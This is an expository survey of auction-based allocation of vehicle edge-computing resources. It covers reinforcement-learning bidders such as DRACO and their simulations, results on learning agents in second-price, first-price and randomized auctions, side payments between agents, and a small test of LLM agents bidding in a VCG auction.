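For high contention, Tan and colleagues remove the load term by assuming that *W* is small. (Tan's thesis assumes instead that the server is almost full, so that 1 − utilisation is close to zero.) They consider only rounds in which the cars have decided to bid, and they state three results:

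1. A bidder's best response is a linear function of its value.
2. The outcome is an equilibrium.
3. The outcome maximizes welfare, which they define as the bidders' total utility.

Tan and colleagues write out the proof for two bidders and one slot and say that it extends to more. The proof builds on *Wireless Channel Allocation Using An Auction Algorithm*, in which Sun, Zheng and Modiano showed that an equilibrium exists when users with limited budgets bid for a radio channel in second-price auctions. Tan and colleagues add the penalty for losing.

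In a single round without budgets, a winner gets *v* − *p* and a loser gets the penalty, −*c*, so winning is better whenever *p* is below *v* + *c*. By the usual second-price argument, with *v* + *c* in place of *v*, the agent should bid *v* + *c* whatever its rivals do.

With *c* = 2 for each of the four cars and two free slots, the result is:

| Car | Best bid | Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
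| 10-car | 12 | wins, pays 6 | 4 |
| 7-car | 9 | wins, pays 6 | 1 |
| 4-car | 6 | loses | −2 |
| 2-car | 4 | loses | −2 |

The winners are the same as without the penalty. Each pays 6 instead of 4, because the highest loser has also raised its bid by 2.

Unequal penalties can change the winners. Suppose the penalty for losing is 1 for the 7-car and 5 for the 4-car. They bid 8 and 9, so the 4-car takes the second slot. The total value of the winning jobs falls from 17 to 14, but the two cars' combined penalty falls from 5 to 1. Welfare is higher by 1 if the penalties reflect real losses, but lower by 3 if a designer chose them only to discourage repeated bids.

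In the 2024 paper, the penalty is the job's value, *v*, multiplied by the user's weight, which is between 0 and 1. Ignoring the agent's other goals, its best bid in a single round is *v* × (1 + weight). A car with a job worth 4 and a weight of 1 therefore bids 8 and outranks a car with a job worth 7 and a weight of 0, which bids 7.

The penalty also serves its main purpose, which is to discourage hopeless bids. Suppose the 4-car's agent expects to pay 3 on average when it wins, with *c* = 2 and *q* = −0.2. If its chance of winning is *P*, its expected reward is *P* × 1 − (1 − *P*) × 2 from bidding and −0.2 from waiting. Bidding is better only if *P* is above 60%. The agent therefore needs to know something about its rivals to decide whether to bid, though not to decide how much.

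### What remains after truthfulness is lost

Tan and colleagues concede that budgets and costs make their auction no longer incentive-compatible. With the penalty alone, the loss is small. Bids then reveal *v* + *c* instead of *v*, which is how much better off the user is with a free slot than with a failed bid. If *c* reflects a real cost, the operator should rank bidders by *v* + *c*, because picking the highest sums maximizes the winners' values minus the losers' penalties. The welfare claim therefore holds in this case.

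Budgets do more damage. In Tan's fuller proof, the best bid becomes

(*v* + *c*) / (1 + λ)

where λ is zero if the budget doesn't limit the bidder and rises as the budget gets tighter. With *v* = 7, *c* = 2 and λ = 0.5, the bid falls from 9 to 6. The bid is still linear in *v*, so with the same penalty and budget pressure an agent bids more for a more valuable job. But λ depends on how often the agent expects to win and at what prices, and a rich user's agent can outbid a poor user's more valuable job. Sun's group found a limit to the resulting loss in one case: with uniformly distributed channel states, Sun and colleagues proved that equilibrium throughput is at least three-quarters of the central optimum.

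Tan's proof has a gap in how it introduces the budget. It requires a bidder's expected payment to be no higher than the bidder's own highest bid. A winner in a second-price auction never pays more than it bid, so this condition always holds and λ is zero. The formula matters only if there is a separate limit, such as a sum of money that must last many rounds.

The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria either, such as the earlier one in which the 4-car and the 2-car each bid 20 and win for nothing. Tan notes that even when a good equilibrium exists, agents aren't guaranteed to converge to it. In the journal version, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Network Resource Allocation through Auction*, Tan, Khalili and colleagues (2022) limit the optimality result to a static setting and say that the mechanism needs complete information, which is impossible to obtain in a changing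 one. For changing conditions, they rely on a learning algorithm and simulations.

### When the auction also makes the best use of capacity

The most valuable jobs may not fill the server, so Tan and colleagues prove a separate result about resource use. This result also requires that a job's value be a linear function of the capacity it needs and that every bidder have some chance of winning.

The first condition makes the bids informative about capacity. In the proof, the constants of the linear function are set so that each bid is proportional to the capacity the job needs. Choosing the higher bid then means choosing the larger job, after an adjustment for fairness between the two bidders. The fairness condition fixes the ratio between the average sizes of the jobs the two bidders win. "Optimal" means that no other allocation with the same ratio uses more capacity.

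Without the link between value and size, welfare and capacity use can conflict, as they did earlier when the 7-car's job was smaller than the 4-car's. Tan and colleagues avoid the conflict by making each agent's value linear in its estimated resource needs. This assumption is plausible for similar jobs from similar cars, but less so when a small job, such as a quick check for a pedestrian, is urgent and a large one can wait.

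### Why would a user keep the load term?

The operator announces the utilisation, but the agent calculates its own reward. In the earlier example, the car has *q* = −0.2 and a job that needs a tenth of capacity. If *W* = 3, the load term makes the agent wait. If the user sets *W* to 0, the agent joins and saves the user a waiting cost of 0.2. The auction doesn't discourage this, because the price of the slot is 0 either way.

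A user who suffers from a busy server already has a private reason to care about load. Adding a load term to the agent's reward changes its behavior only when the term makes the agent act against its user's interest, and a self-interested user would then remove the term.

This problem does not arise if one party controls all the rewards, as Wolpert and Tumer's designer did. The owner of a fleet could give all its cars a load term, and a carmaker could ship agents whose rewards drivers cannot edit. But Tan and colleagues set out to serve users who decide for themselves. In the first design in Tan's thesis, each bidder starts with a given *W*. In a later design, each bidder has its own weights, and a weight of 0 means it ignores the system's goals. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the operator and the computing sites "cannot force the bidders to consider system objectives".

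Tan and colleagues argue there that agents benefit from considering the system's goals anyway. In their simulations, fairer outcomes coincided with fewer failed requests, and they conclude that agents who learn this connection also do better on their private goals. The correlation could equally arise because both results improve when agents bid well. They also report that failure rates and fairness hardly changed with the users' weights. If so, a user loses little by ignoring the system's goals, and the operator gains little when a user adopts them. A more direct test would set one user's system weights to zero, keep everyone else's fixed, and compare that user's results before and after.

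*Learning to Bid Long-Term* raises the same problem in a simpler setting, with six agents and one item per round. Agents that pursued their own long-term profit reduced the total payoff. When Tan and colleagues replaced the profit signal with a fairness score, the agents' average payoff rose. So agents can all be better off if they all pursue fairness. But one agent might do better still by returning to profit while the other five keep pursuing fairness, and comparing two groups of identical agents cannot rule this out.

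### Charging for load instead

The operator could put the same incentive into the payment by charging *W* × (share of capacity) for every job it admits. In low contention, a user whose agent joins saves the waiting cost and pays the charge, so the user's gain is again −*q* − *W* × (the job's share). At *W* = 3, the car from the example would save 0.2 and pay 0.3 by joining, so waiting is better for its user and the agent waits. The user cannot escape the charge by editing the agent's reward.

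A charge can also correct the problem of counting the load once. If load harms each of the five users separately and *W* = 1, a job that uses a tenth of capacity lowers its own user's reward by 0.1 and the other four users' rewards by 0.4 in total. The user already bears its own loss, so the charge should equal the remaining 0.4. Joining then changes the user's utility by 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which matches the fall in total reward from 4.0 to 3.7 in the table above. VCG follows the same principle, but the harm to others here is slower service rather than a lost slot.

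For jobs of equal size, the operator can apply the charge as a minimum price. Suppose each job costs the operator 3 in energy, and only the 10-car and the 2-car want the two available slots. With no minimum price, both jobs run and welfare is 12 − 6 = 6. With a minimum price of 3, the 2-car stays out and welfare is 10 − 3 = 7. When all four cars bid and losing carries no penalty, the auction price is already 4, so the minimum price has no effect.

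To set the charge, the operator needs to know the cost of load and how much capacity each job uses, but not *v*, *q* or *c*. It should not rely on the agents' own estimates of capacity, because they would then have a reason to underreport. It could instead charge for the capacity each job actually uses. In the 2022 design, the computing sites already update their estimates from repeated runs of the same service.

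Users who send jobs pay more under a charge than under a load term, and returning the money can bring back the incentive problems that refunds cause in VCG. A charge also affects a self-interested agent only if its user gives up something by paying, such as money or credits needed for later jobs. Tan's thesis states that the payoff in its simulations "does not have any practical implication" and serves only to induce certain behaviour. If bids are made in points that the user doesn't value, the user can remove the price from the agent's reward as easily as the load term.

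## How the vehicle agents learn and what the simulations found

The proofs for the vehicle auction apply to bidders who already respond perfectly to one another. In 2022, Tan and colleagues built DRACO, an algorithm meant to let agents learn good responses by trial and error, and tested it in simulation. DRACO and its two successors, which appeared by 2024, are early attempts to let self-interested learners share computing power through an auction.

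### What an agent sees and decides

Before each round, a car's agent knows the job type, required capacity and deadline of each of its open requests. It also knows the number of bidders, the utilisation, the prices in earlier rounds and its own last reward. It has no information about individual rivals, so it uses past prices as a substitute. The agent looks at several recent rounds together because the meaning of a price depends on whether prices are rising or falling.

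The agent then produces two numbers for each type of job, one for back-off and one for the price. If the back-off number is above a preset threshold, the car bids. Otherwise it waits for a time that depends on the back-off number. A higher threshold makes the car wait more often.

DRACO learns these choices with an actor-critic method, which uses two neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much better than average the agent can expect to do from a given situation onwards. After each round the agent calculates

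surprise = reward − average reward + value of new situation − value of old situation

Suppose, ignoring the load term, that the 7-car wins at a price of 4 and earns 3. Its average reward so far is 1, and the critic's estimates are 5 for the new situation and 6 for the old one. The surprise is 3 − 1 + 5 − 6 = 1. Because the surprise is positive, the actor becomes more likely to act the same way in similar situations. A negative surprise would make it less likely to do so. The critic also corrects its estimates.

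The actor outputs a bell curve, and the agent draws its back-off number and price from it at random. If the curve is centred on a price of 5 and a draw of 5.6 turns out well, the centre moves up a little. A single curve covers both numbers, so the agent can also learn combinations, such as a low price with a long wait.

### Why the agent also imitates itself

An actor-critic learner looks for the best response to what its rivals are doing now. When all the cars do this at once, their bidding can cycle. For example, after a round with few bids and a low price, all four cars might bid. The price then jumps, all four back off, and the server sits idle until they return together.

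To dampen such swings, Tan and colleagues use fictitious self-play. It builds on fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to its rivals' average past behaviour. In DRACO, a second model learns to predict the agent's own past actions from its requests and the public information, without using prices or rewards. The agent mixes this average behaviour with the actor's best response. In round *t*,

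action = (1 − 1/*t*) × average behaviour + (1/*t*) × best response

The best response has full weight in round 1, a weight of 10% in round 10 and 0.1% in round 1,000. (Tan and colleagues' text describes a random choice with these probabilities, while their pseudocode averages the two actions.)

This fade may be too fast. Ordinary fictitious play averages past best responses, so the first one counts for only 1/*t* after *t* rounds. DRACO's second model trains on the actions the agent actually took, and those already consist mostly of average behaviour. If the model computed an exact average for one recurring situation, the weight of the agent's very first action would be

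(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × …

This product never falls below 1/2. An agent that first bid 2, and whose best response was 8 from then on, would settle at 5. A neural network trained gradually does not compute an exact average, so the simulated cars may have adapted much better than this. But the formula makes behaviour settle whether or not the agent has found a good strategy, so a flat learning curve is weak evidence of equilibrium.

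For low contention, Tan and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an actor-critic learner reaches equilibrium in a potential game. They prove that an equilibrium also exists under high contention, but not that learning converges when cars compete for scarce slots. They acknowledge that fictitious self-play converges only in certain classes of games and may not converge in theirs, which has many players and a continuous range of bids. They kept it because it performed much better in their tests than the actor-critic learner alone.

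### Thirty cars and two servers

The main simulation had 30 stationary cars, a roadside admission unit, a computing site next to it and another further away. Each job had a deadline of 50 or 300 milliseconds and consisted of one or two tasks that needed 3 or 30 units of capacity. Tan and colleagues varied the system's capacity from 50 to 230 units and let cars rebid once or up to five times.

The simulations compared DRACO with cars that did not learn. The same load-balancing program distributed jobs between the sites in both cases. A non-learning car gave all its requests the same priority, so the admission unit handled them in order of arrival.

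| Measure | Learning cars compared with non-learning cars | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 40% fewer on average | all settings |
| Rebids | 32% fewer on average | up to five rebids allowed |
| Use of the remote site | up to 18% higher | scarce capacity, one rebid allowed |
| Variation in that site's load | up to 21% lower | one rebid allowed |
| Capacity needed to keep failures at 2% | 38% less | one rebid allowed |

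In one training run with a capacity of 60, 14% of requests failed with learning cars and 20% with non-learning ones. Much of the gain came from the remote site, where the learning cars' requests produced a steadier load. With non-learning cars, the admission unit relied on outdated load reports, and the site swung between overload and idleness.

Learning cars had fewer failed requests than non-learning cars, but the gap shrank when cars could rebid five times, because a non-learning car could often succeed by trying again. Those retries required extra radio messages. Learning cars also rebid less. This difference was small when capacity was scarce, because both kinds of car then rebid often, and it grew as capacity increased.

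It is hard to say what caused these gains because switching from the baseline's non-learning cars to DRACO introduced learning, bids that set priorities and deliberate waiting together. Any sensible way of ordering requests might have produced some of the improvement. For example, every request already stated its deadline, so the admission unit could have served the most urgent jobs first without an auction. Running the same auction with fixed honest bids and random waiting times would have isolated the effect of learning.

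Tan and colleagues also do not compare DRACO with an optimal central scheduler that has full information. A failure rate of 14% would be excellent if that scheduler failed 13% of the time, but poor if it failed 5% of the time. Such a scheduler would be unrealistic on the road, but the simulator has enough information to calculate at least an approximate benchmark.

### Waiting instead of paying

Each car had an equal chance of starting with a high or a low budget. According to Tan, the budget in these tests capped each bid and reset after every round. A car with a low budget couldn't save money for an urgent job, but it could wait for a cheaper round. For example, a car that can bid at most 5 for a job worth 7 loses while the price is 6, but gets a slot if the price drops to 3 before the deadline.

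The learning cars learned this strategy. With a capacity of 50, cars that bid less than average waited longer than cars that bid more, whatever their deadlines. Both groups waited longer when their deadlines allowed. Extra capacity shortened the waits, but low bidders still waited longer. In a separate comparison at a capacity of 70, learning reduced failures more for low-budget cars than for high-budget ones.

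This is good evidence that agents can learn a useful trade-off from prices and results alone. The link to budgets is less direct, because Tan and colleagues sorted the cars in the waiting analysis by their actual bids. The low bidders may therefore include some cars with high budgets whose jobs could wait. The failure rate also misses some of the harm of waiting, since a job with a 300-millisecond deadline counts as a success whether it finishes after 20 milliseconds or 290.

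### A junction with moving cars

The second test used a simulated junction with a traffic light, based on a real street map. Cars had to send image-segmentation jobs every 100 milliseconds and motion-planning jobs every 500, and each job had to finish before the next one of its type was due. During training, cars drove at 10 km/h, one arrived every 2.2 seconds and capacity was plentiful. DRACO's failure rate fell to about 2% in training, but was 4% when Tan and colleagues tested it with new traffic in the same environment.

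They then raised the speed to 30 km/h, let a car arrive every second and cut the capacity. The number of cars now fluctuated between 14 and 30. Although the learning cars were not retrained for these conditions, they still had fewer failures than the baseline. Tan's thesis reports a reduction of 18% in the original traffic and 20% in the busier traffic, about half the 40% average in the first simulation.

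### Rewards that arrive late

DRACO's budget resets after every round, so overspending in one round has no effect on later bids. In *Learning to Bid Long-Term*, Tan and colleagues removed this simplification. Their six bidders played games of 150 rounds. Each had a pool of money and paid a fixed cost every round, plus another cost if it bid and lost. A winner was busy for a while and could not bid. A bidder that ran out of money received a penalty and started again.

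The new learner receives an extra reward at the end of each game and has two additional parts to use it. One estimates how much each round contributed to the final reward and weights that round's payoff accordingly. The other adds a bonus for situations the agent predicts poorly, which encourages it to explore before the final reward arrives.

In the first experiment, each agent's final reward was its own accumulated profit. Of the six bidders, two used the full learner, two used a version without the first part, and two used the older short-term algorithm. The full learners earned the most, at the expense of the others. When all six used the full learner, the total payoff was higher than in the mixed group, but only four reached the highest payoff.

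Tan and colleagues then replaced the final profit reward with a fairness score shared by all six:

fairness = (sum of the agents' payments)² / (number of agents × sum of the squared payments)

If each of the six agents receives 10, the score is 3,600 / 3,600 = 1. If four receive 10 and two receive nothing, it is 1,600 / 2,400, or about 0.67. The new reward raised both the average payoff and the fairness score. It did not remove profit altogether, since the agents still learned from their payoffs in each round.

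The higher payoff does not prove that welfare rose. In one of the two auctions, the bidders were sellers, and a winner's payoff was the money the buyer paid. The sellers' average payoff could have risen because they wasted less on losing bids, which would be a real saving. It could also have risen because the buyer paid more, for example because sellers stopped undercutting each other. Tan and colleagues' measure of social welfare adds up the bidders' payoffs and leaves out the buyer, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

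In the other auction, bidders were buyers and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Tan and colleagues use an unusual payoff, the winner's bid minus the price, multiplied by the length of the service. At a price of 4 and a length of 1, a bid of 7 earns 3 and a bid of 10 earns 6 for the same item. Agents therefore have a reason to bid as high as they can, which they would not have if the payoff were value minus price, so the results are a poor guide to how the same learners would behave in an ordinary second-price auction.

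### Would one user switch back to profit?

None of the experiments tests whether one user would gain by returning to profit while the other five keep pursuing fairness. The mixed groups combined different learning algorithms, but all their agents pursued profit. Their results suggest that the user would gain from switching, at least at first, because aggressive learners took payoff from less aggressive ones, and Tan observes that agents become less aggressive under the fairness reward. The shared score would not deter the user, because it would fall equally for all six agents and the user would no longer be using it.

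Tan excludes malicious agents, which aim to reduce welfare even when this harms them too. But a purely selfish agent may also have reasons to harm its rivals. In the four-car auction, the 4-car's agent could bid 6.9 instead of 4. It would still lose, but the 10-car and the 7-car would each pay 6.9. If budgets last for many rounds, as they do in the later experiments, making rivals spend more now can make a slot cheaper to win later. However, if a rival lowers its bid, the 4-car could win and pay too much. Tests with a bidder trained to exploit the others would show whether such strategies benefit the bidder.

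### Better learners at the same junction

Tan also ran the long-term learner at the traffic junction, adding a reward for accumulated profit every 2,000 milliseconds. It had 34% fewer failures than DRACO in the original traffic and 23% fewer in the busier traffic. Both used the same allocation mechanism, so these gains came from the new learner and its extra reward. They are the clearest evidence in this line of work that the choice of learning method matters. In the journal version, Tan and colleagues report reductions of up to 30% in failures, communication overhead and load variation.

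Tan then gave cars different values for their jobs and found almost no correlation (0.008) between a car's value and its failure rate. Tan concludes that the mechanism is robust, because agents make up for differences in their starting conditions by adjusting their bids and waiting times. This result is good for an operator who wants equal service but a concern for one who wants high welfare, since an auction is supposed to make valuable jobs fail less often. The auction may still have served high-value jobs sooner, but there is no evidence in the failure rates that it favoured them.

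The third algorithm, published in a journal in 2024, handles users whose goals change. Tan and colleagues defined six short-term and long-term goals, some for the user and some for the system, and regularly drew new private weights on these goals for each user. Before deployment, the agents train in short bursts with different weights and send their model updates to a coordinator, which combines them into one general model that can adapt quickly to new weights. After deployment, each agent retrains briefly whenever its predictions of long-term rewards get worse, and shares nothing further. The limits on sharing information therefore apply to the auction but not to the training before deployment, which depends on cooperation that competing carmakers might not agree to.

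In the thesis version of the tests, this algorithm had 16% fewer failures than the long-term learner and 30% fewer than a plain actor-critic learner. Its average fairness score was 0.92, against 0.89 and 0.86. Some of this advantage probably came from extra retraining, since users' weights kept changing during the test. The new agents could retrain throughout and spent about 12% of their time doing so, while the long-term learner retrained only at the start and the plain actor-critic learner never retrained.

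Tan also mixed cars using the new algorithm with cars using the long-term learner at the same junction. Cars with the older learner had fewer failures than when all the cars used it, and the gap between the two groups halved. A few cars with the new algorithm were enough to produce this effect, and their own results hardly changed. In the six-bidder game, by contrast, stronger learners gained at the others' expense. One plausible reason for the difference is that a car that times its requests well leaves more usable capacity for everyone, whereas only one agent can win each item in the six-bidder game. Again, the two groups differed in both their algorithms and their retraining, so the result does not show whether a user should drop the system's goals.

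These simulations compare a few learners from one research group. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*, a benchmark study from March 2026, aims to separate the difficulties that such learners face in vehicle networks ("V2X" stands for vehicle-to-everything communication). This would address a weakness of the earlier tests, which often changed several things at once. Several of the learning methods that the study cites, including hysteretic Q-learning and QMIX, were developed for cooperative teams whose members work towards a common reward. Good results with these methods would therefore not show that car owners with competing goals would choose to use them.

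## Why a truthful auction may not produce truthful learners

Budgets and penalties stop the vehicle auction from being truthful. A plain second-price auction is truthful, but an agent that learns from results may never start bidding its true value in one, even after millions of rounds.

Suppose the 7-car and the 4-car compete for one slot in every round, and their jobs are always worth 7 and 4. Each agent bids a whole number no higher than its value. Both learn by multiplicative weights, another name for the exponential weights method described earlier. In the version that Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) set out in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, an agent takes these steps:

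1. Give every possible bid a weight of 1.
2. Pick a bid at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out what each possible bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid.
4. Multiply each bid's weight by *e* raised to the power η × (what the bid would have earned), and return to step 2.

The learning rate η controls how strongly each round changes the weights. For *T* rounds, a usual choice is about 1/√*T*. With η = 0.1, the 7-car's weights change as follows if the 4-car bids 4 ten times in a row:

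| 7-car's possible bids | Utility per round | Weight after 10 rounds | Probability of each bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 4 (a tie) | 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 6.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 20.1 | 29% |

The 7-car's agent quickly learns to bid 5 or more. The 4-car's agent then stops learning, because all its bids, from 0 to 4, lose and earn nothing, so step 4 multiplies every weight by 1. Its weights change only in rounds when the 7-car bids 3 or less, and those rounds soon become rare.

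Kolumbus and Nisan proved this observation for two such agents with fixed values. Bidding 4 never does worse for the 4-car than its other bids, so the probability of that bid never drops below its initial 1/5. The 7-car therefore keeps facing bids of 4, and the probability of its own low bids shrinks geometrically. As a result, the 4-car's agent gets only a limited amount of useful experience, however long the auction runs, and it continues to bid 0, 1, 2 and 3 some of the time. The 7-car's agent ends up equally likely to bid 5, 6 or 7, because all three always earn the same.

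In the simulation, where the two agents had values of 1 and 0.5, the higher-value agent won almost every auction and paid about 0.27 on average. If the loser's bids had stayed evenly spread between 0 and 0.5, the price would have averaged 0.25, so the loser learned very little. The result was similar with another standard no-regret algorithm and in an auction of two advertising slots.

The losing agent has no regret, since no bid up to its value would have earned it anything. The allocation is also efficient, because the user who values the item at 1 gets it. But under VCG the winner should pay 0.5, the value the other user gives up, so a price of 0.27 understates the harm the winner causes.

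### Lying to one's own agent

When the price is too low, users who should lose can gain by overstating their values. For example, one user may value an item at 0.4 and another at 0.5. If both tell their agents the truth, the first user loses and gets nothing. If the first user instead tells its agent that the item is worth 1, the agent learns to bid above 0.5 and pays about 0.27 on average. The user gains about 0.13 per auction, while welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

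This is consistent with the proof that the auction is truthful, which assumes that rivals' bids are fixed. Against an honest bid of 0.5, the exaggeration would cost the user 0.1. But over many rounds, the user's report to its own agent changes what the rival's agent learns to bid.

Kolumbus and Nisan simulated 50,000 auctions for each of a range of reported values and found that the more a user exaggerated the item's value to their agent, the more the user gained. An agent told that the item is worth a great deal has few possible bids below 0.5, so it makes few low bids early on. This gives the rival's agent fewer chances to learn that higher bids are better.

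The other user could exaggerate too, but if the first user reports a value of 10, the other has to report more than 10 to win. It would then pay around 5 on average for an item worth 0.5, so it does better to accept losing. The users can therefore reach an equilibrium in which the one who values the item less wins every time. Kolumbus and Nisan found many equilibria among the users' reports and no natural way to predict which one users would reach.

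The damage has some limit. The loser's agent bids high at least as often as it bids low, so the average price is at least about half the value the loser reported to it. Exaggeration therefore benefits a user only if their true value is more than half of what the rival reports.

### When winners pay their own bids

In a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid, agents have to bid below their values to profit. This makes it safe for users to tell their agents the truth. If two users have values of 1 and 0.5, the higher-value agent tries to win with the lowest bid it can. Whenever it drops to 0.4, a bid of 0.45 would have won the other agent a profit, so that agent's weights shift towards higher bids. This continues until the winner has to bid about 0.5. The users then get the same outcome as in a second-price auction with honest bids, and exaggerating their values would gain them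 nothing in the long run.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for two agents with fixed values that use "mean-based" algorithms. These algorithms, which include multiplicative weights, rarely choose a bid whose past results are clearly worse than another's. The proof also assumes that the agents' bidding settles into a stable long-run pattern. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that the result holds for multiplicative weights without this assumption.

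Having no regret would not by itself guarantee the operator a competitive price. Suppose two users both value the item at 1, and their agents bid the same amount as each other in every round, bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 in a quarter of the rounds each. They split the wins at an average price of 0.46. No fixed bid would earn either agent noticeably more, so they have no regret, yet the operator receives less than half of the competitive price of 1. Each agent could follow this schedule and switch to ordinary learning if the other departed from it.

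The advantage of first-price rules can also disappear when the slots differ in quality. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two advertising slots, one attracting half as many clicks as the other. Two agents with equal values outbid each other in small steps until the price reached half their value. Then one dropped its bid to 0 and took the worse slot, and the bids began to rise again. Here the users had a reason to misreport. In equilibrium, one user exaggerates its value as much as possible, the other reports 54% of its true value, and together they keep 89% of the welfare. The operator receives the remaining 11%, compared with 31% if both users reported honestly.

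Other learning methods may reverse the comparison. Aggarwal and colleagues cite experiments in which Q-learners colluded in first-price auctions but learned to bid truthfully in second-price ones.

### Values that change from round to round

A year before Kolumbus and Nisan's paper, Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) proved a seemingly opposite result in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*. In their model, mean-based agents converge to honest bids, both in second-price auctions and in VCG auctions of several advertising slots.

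Their model differs in two ways. Each bidder's value is drawn afresh in every round, and any possible value has a positive chance of being the highest among the rivals. All the agents also begin with a period of purely random bidding. During that period, an honest bid is sometimes better than any given alternative and never worse, so it builds up a lead over the alternatives. Once the rivals bid honestly, their changing values make their bids random again, and the lead keeps growing. Most of the proof concerns the time in between, when the agents are still learning from one another.

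Either difference can give the losing agent the experience it lacked. Kolumbus and Nisan point to the random bidding. If the 7-car's agent bid evenly between 0 and 7 for 1,000 rounds, a bid of 4 would earn the 4-car about 62 more in total than a bid of 3. With η = 0.1, that would make a bid of 4 about 500 times as likely as a bid of 3. Aggarwal and colleagues point to the changing values, and argue that the most important factor is whether the ranking of the bidders stays the same. If the 4-car sometimes has a job worth 9, or the 7-car sometimes has one worth 2, both agents gain experience of bidding close to the price.

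So honest learning is more plausible for cars whose jobs vary from minute to minute than for advertisers whose values, as Aggarwal and colleagues note, may stay the same for a day or a week. Honest learning is also less plausible if one user's jobs are always worth more than another's.

For two bidders with ten equally likely values, the theorem's conditions require about 890,000 rounds of random bidding, and guaranteeing honest bids with a probability near 99% takes about 7.7 million. Feng and colleagues' simulated agents converged much faster. Still, random bids send slots to the wrong users while they last, and a user whose agent is already winning has little reason to accept those losses so that a rival's agent can learn.

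### An operator that adds the randomness

Aggarwal and colleagues extended the negative result from second-price auctions to deterministic truthful auctions in general. They kept two bidders with fixed values but allowed the agents to learn at different speeds. The winner's agent makes low bids for a number of rounds proportional to 1 / (winner's learning rate). Each of those rounds changes the loser's weights by an amount proportional to the loser's learning rate. How much the loser learns in total therefore depends on

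loser's learning rate / winner's learning rate

If the ratio of the loser's learning rate to the winner's stays bounded as the number of rounds grows, the loser learns to bid below its value on average. If the ratio grows without limit, the loser learns to bid truthfully in second-price auctions and many others. For example, over a million rounds the winner might use a learning rate of 0.001 and the loser 0.03.

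But an agent doesn't know in advance whether it will lose. When agents choose their rates before their values are drawn from the same distribution, the chance that the loser fails to become truthful is at least one half. The loser also has no reason to choose a faster rate, because it earns nothing either way. A minimum price doesn't solve the problem, because whenever both values are above it, the loser still bids too low and the operator still collects too little.

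Their remedy is to make every dishonest bid costly, even for an agent that would normally lose. In the "staircase" auction, bids lie between 0 and 1. The operator picks one of the two bidders by a coin toss and gives it the item with a probability equal to its bid. A payment that makes honesty best is half of the winner's own bid. An agent with value *v* that bids *b* then has

expected utility = *vb*/2 − *b*²/4

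The agent's expected payoff is highest at *b* = *v*, and any other bid lowers it by (*v* − *b*)²/4. An agent with a value of 0.5 expects 0.0625 from an honest bid and 0.0525 from a bid of 0.3, whatever its rival does. The difference is small but accumulates over repeated rounds.

On its own, the staircase auction would be wasteful. With values of 1 and 0.5, it leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time and yields an average welfare of 0.625 instead of 1. The operator can run the second-price auction in 98% of rounds and the staircase in the other 2%, and reveal which one applies only after the bids are in. Honest bids are still strictly best, and the average welfare loss is only 0.0075 per round. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that the share of random rounds can shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows, while mean-based agents still converge to honest bids. A user's gain from lying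 to its own agent also shrinks towards zero.

An operator loses even less revenue by putting all the randomness at the start. Compared with honest bids in a second-price auction, keeping one rule throughout loses revenue on the order of *T*^(3/4) over *T* rounds, while starting with the staircase and then switching to the second-price auction loses only about √*T*. For a million rounds, these figures are about 32,000 and 1,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. The constants matter because the second bound also grows with the square of the number of possible bids. The operator must fix the switching time in advance, since a time that depended on the bids would give agents a new reason to manipulate them. If the users' values later change, the agents may need another random phase.

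### Language models as bidders

An agent built on a language model can read the rules instead of relying on trial and error. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this with three agents in a single-item VCG auction, which is the same as a second-price auction. The item was worth 90 to one agent and at most 65 to the others. They ran 30 trials with each of two models from Meta's Llama family.

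| Model | Right agent won | Winner bid exactly 90 | Range of winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75–100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a truthful auction doesn't guarantee truthful agents, and that an operator who checks only the allocation would miss the difference. This is right, but the smaller model's errors don't reduce its payoff here. Any bid between 75 and 100 beats honest rivals at 65 and wins at the same price, so the payoff is flat over this range, as it is for the 7-car between 5 and 7. A bid of 75 would be a mistake if a rival bid 80, and a bid of 100 would be a mistake if a rival bid 95. Testing the models against such rivals would show whether they understand the auction or merely bid somewhere near their value.

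The trials were also separate auctions, so they cannot show whether a language model would learn to exploit its rivals over many rounds. Both models were well behind the best available at the time of the study.

### Agents that pay each other

Low prices can also come from a deal between users. In the auction of one slot, the 7-car's user could have its agent pay the 4-car's agent 0.1 whenever the latter bids 0. The 4-car would lose anyway, and any other losing bid earns it nothing, so its agent learns to bid 0. The 7-car then gets the slot for free, which leaves its user with 6.9 after the side payment and the operator with nothing.

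*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies auctions in which users first choose rules for what their agents will pay one another, and no-regret agents then bid for many rounds. In second-price auctions whose two highest values differ, making no payments is never an equilibrium among the users. The paper also constructs an approximate equilibrium, for any number of bidders, in which the bidders keep all the welfare and the operator's revenue falls to zero. In this equilibrium, the highest-value user pays the others a little for bidding 0 and commits to paying them a very large sum if its own agent bids anything but its true value. This forces its agent to bid truthfully, so the others cannot profitably outbid it.

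Users have a reason to make payments in first-price auctions too, at least with mean-based agents. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5. If only the higher-value user pays, its best rule is to pay 0.25 each time the lower-value user's agent bids 0. That agent doesn't always bid 0 and wins about 18% of the auctions, so the payments also reduce welfare. The table compares the long-run averages per auction for these values.

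| Auction | Operator | Higher-value user | Lower-value user | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, honest bids | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-price, learned bids | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-price, side payments | 0 | almost 1 | just above 0 | 1 |
| First-price, learned bids | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
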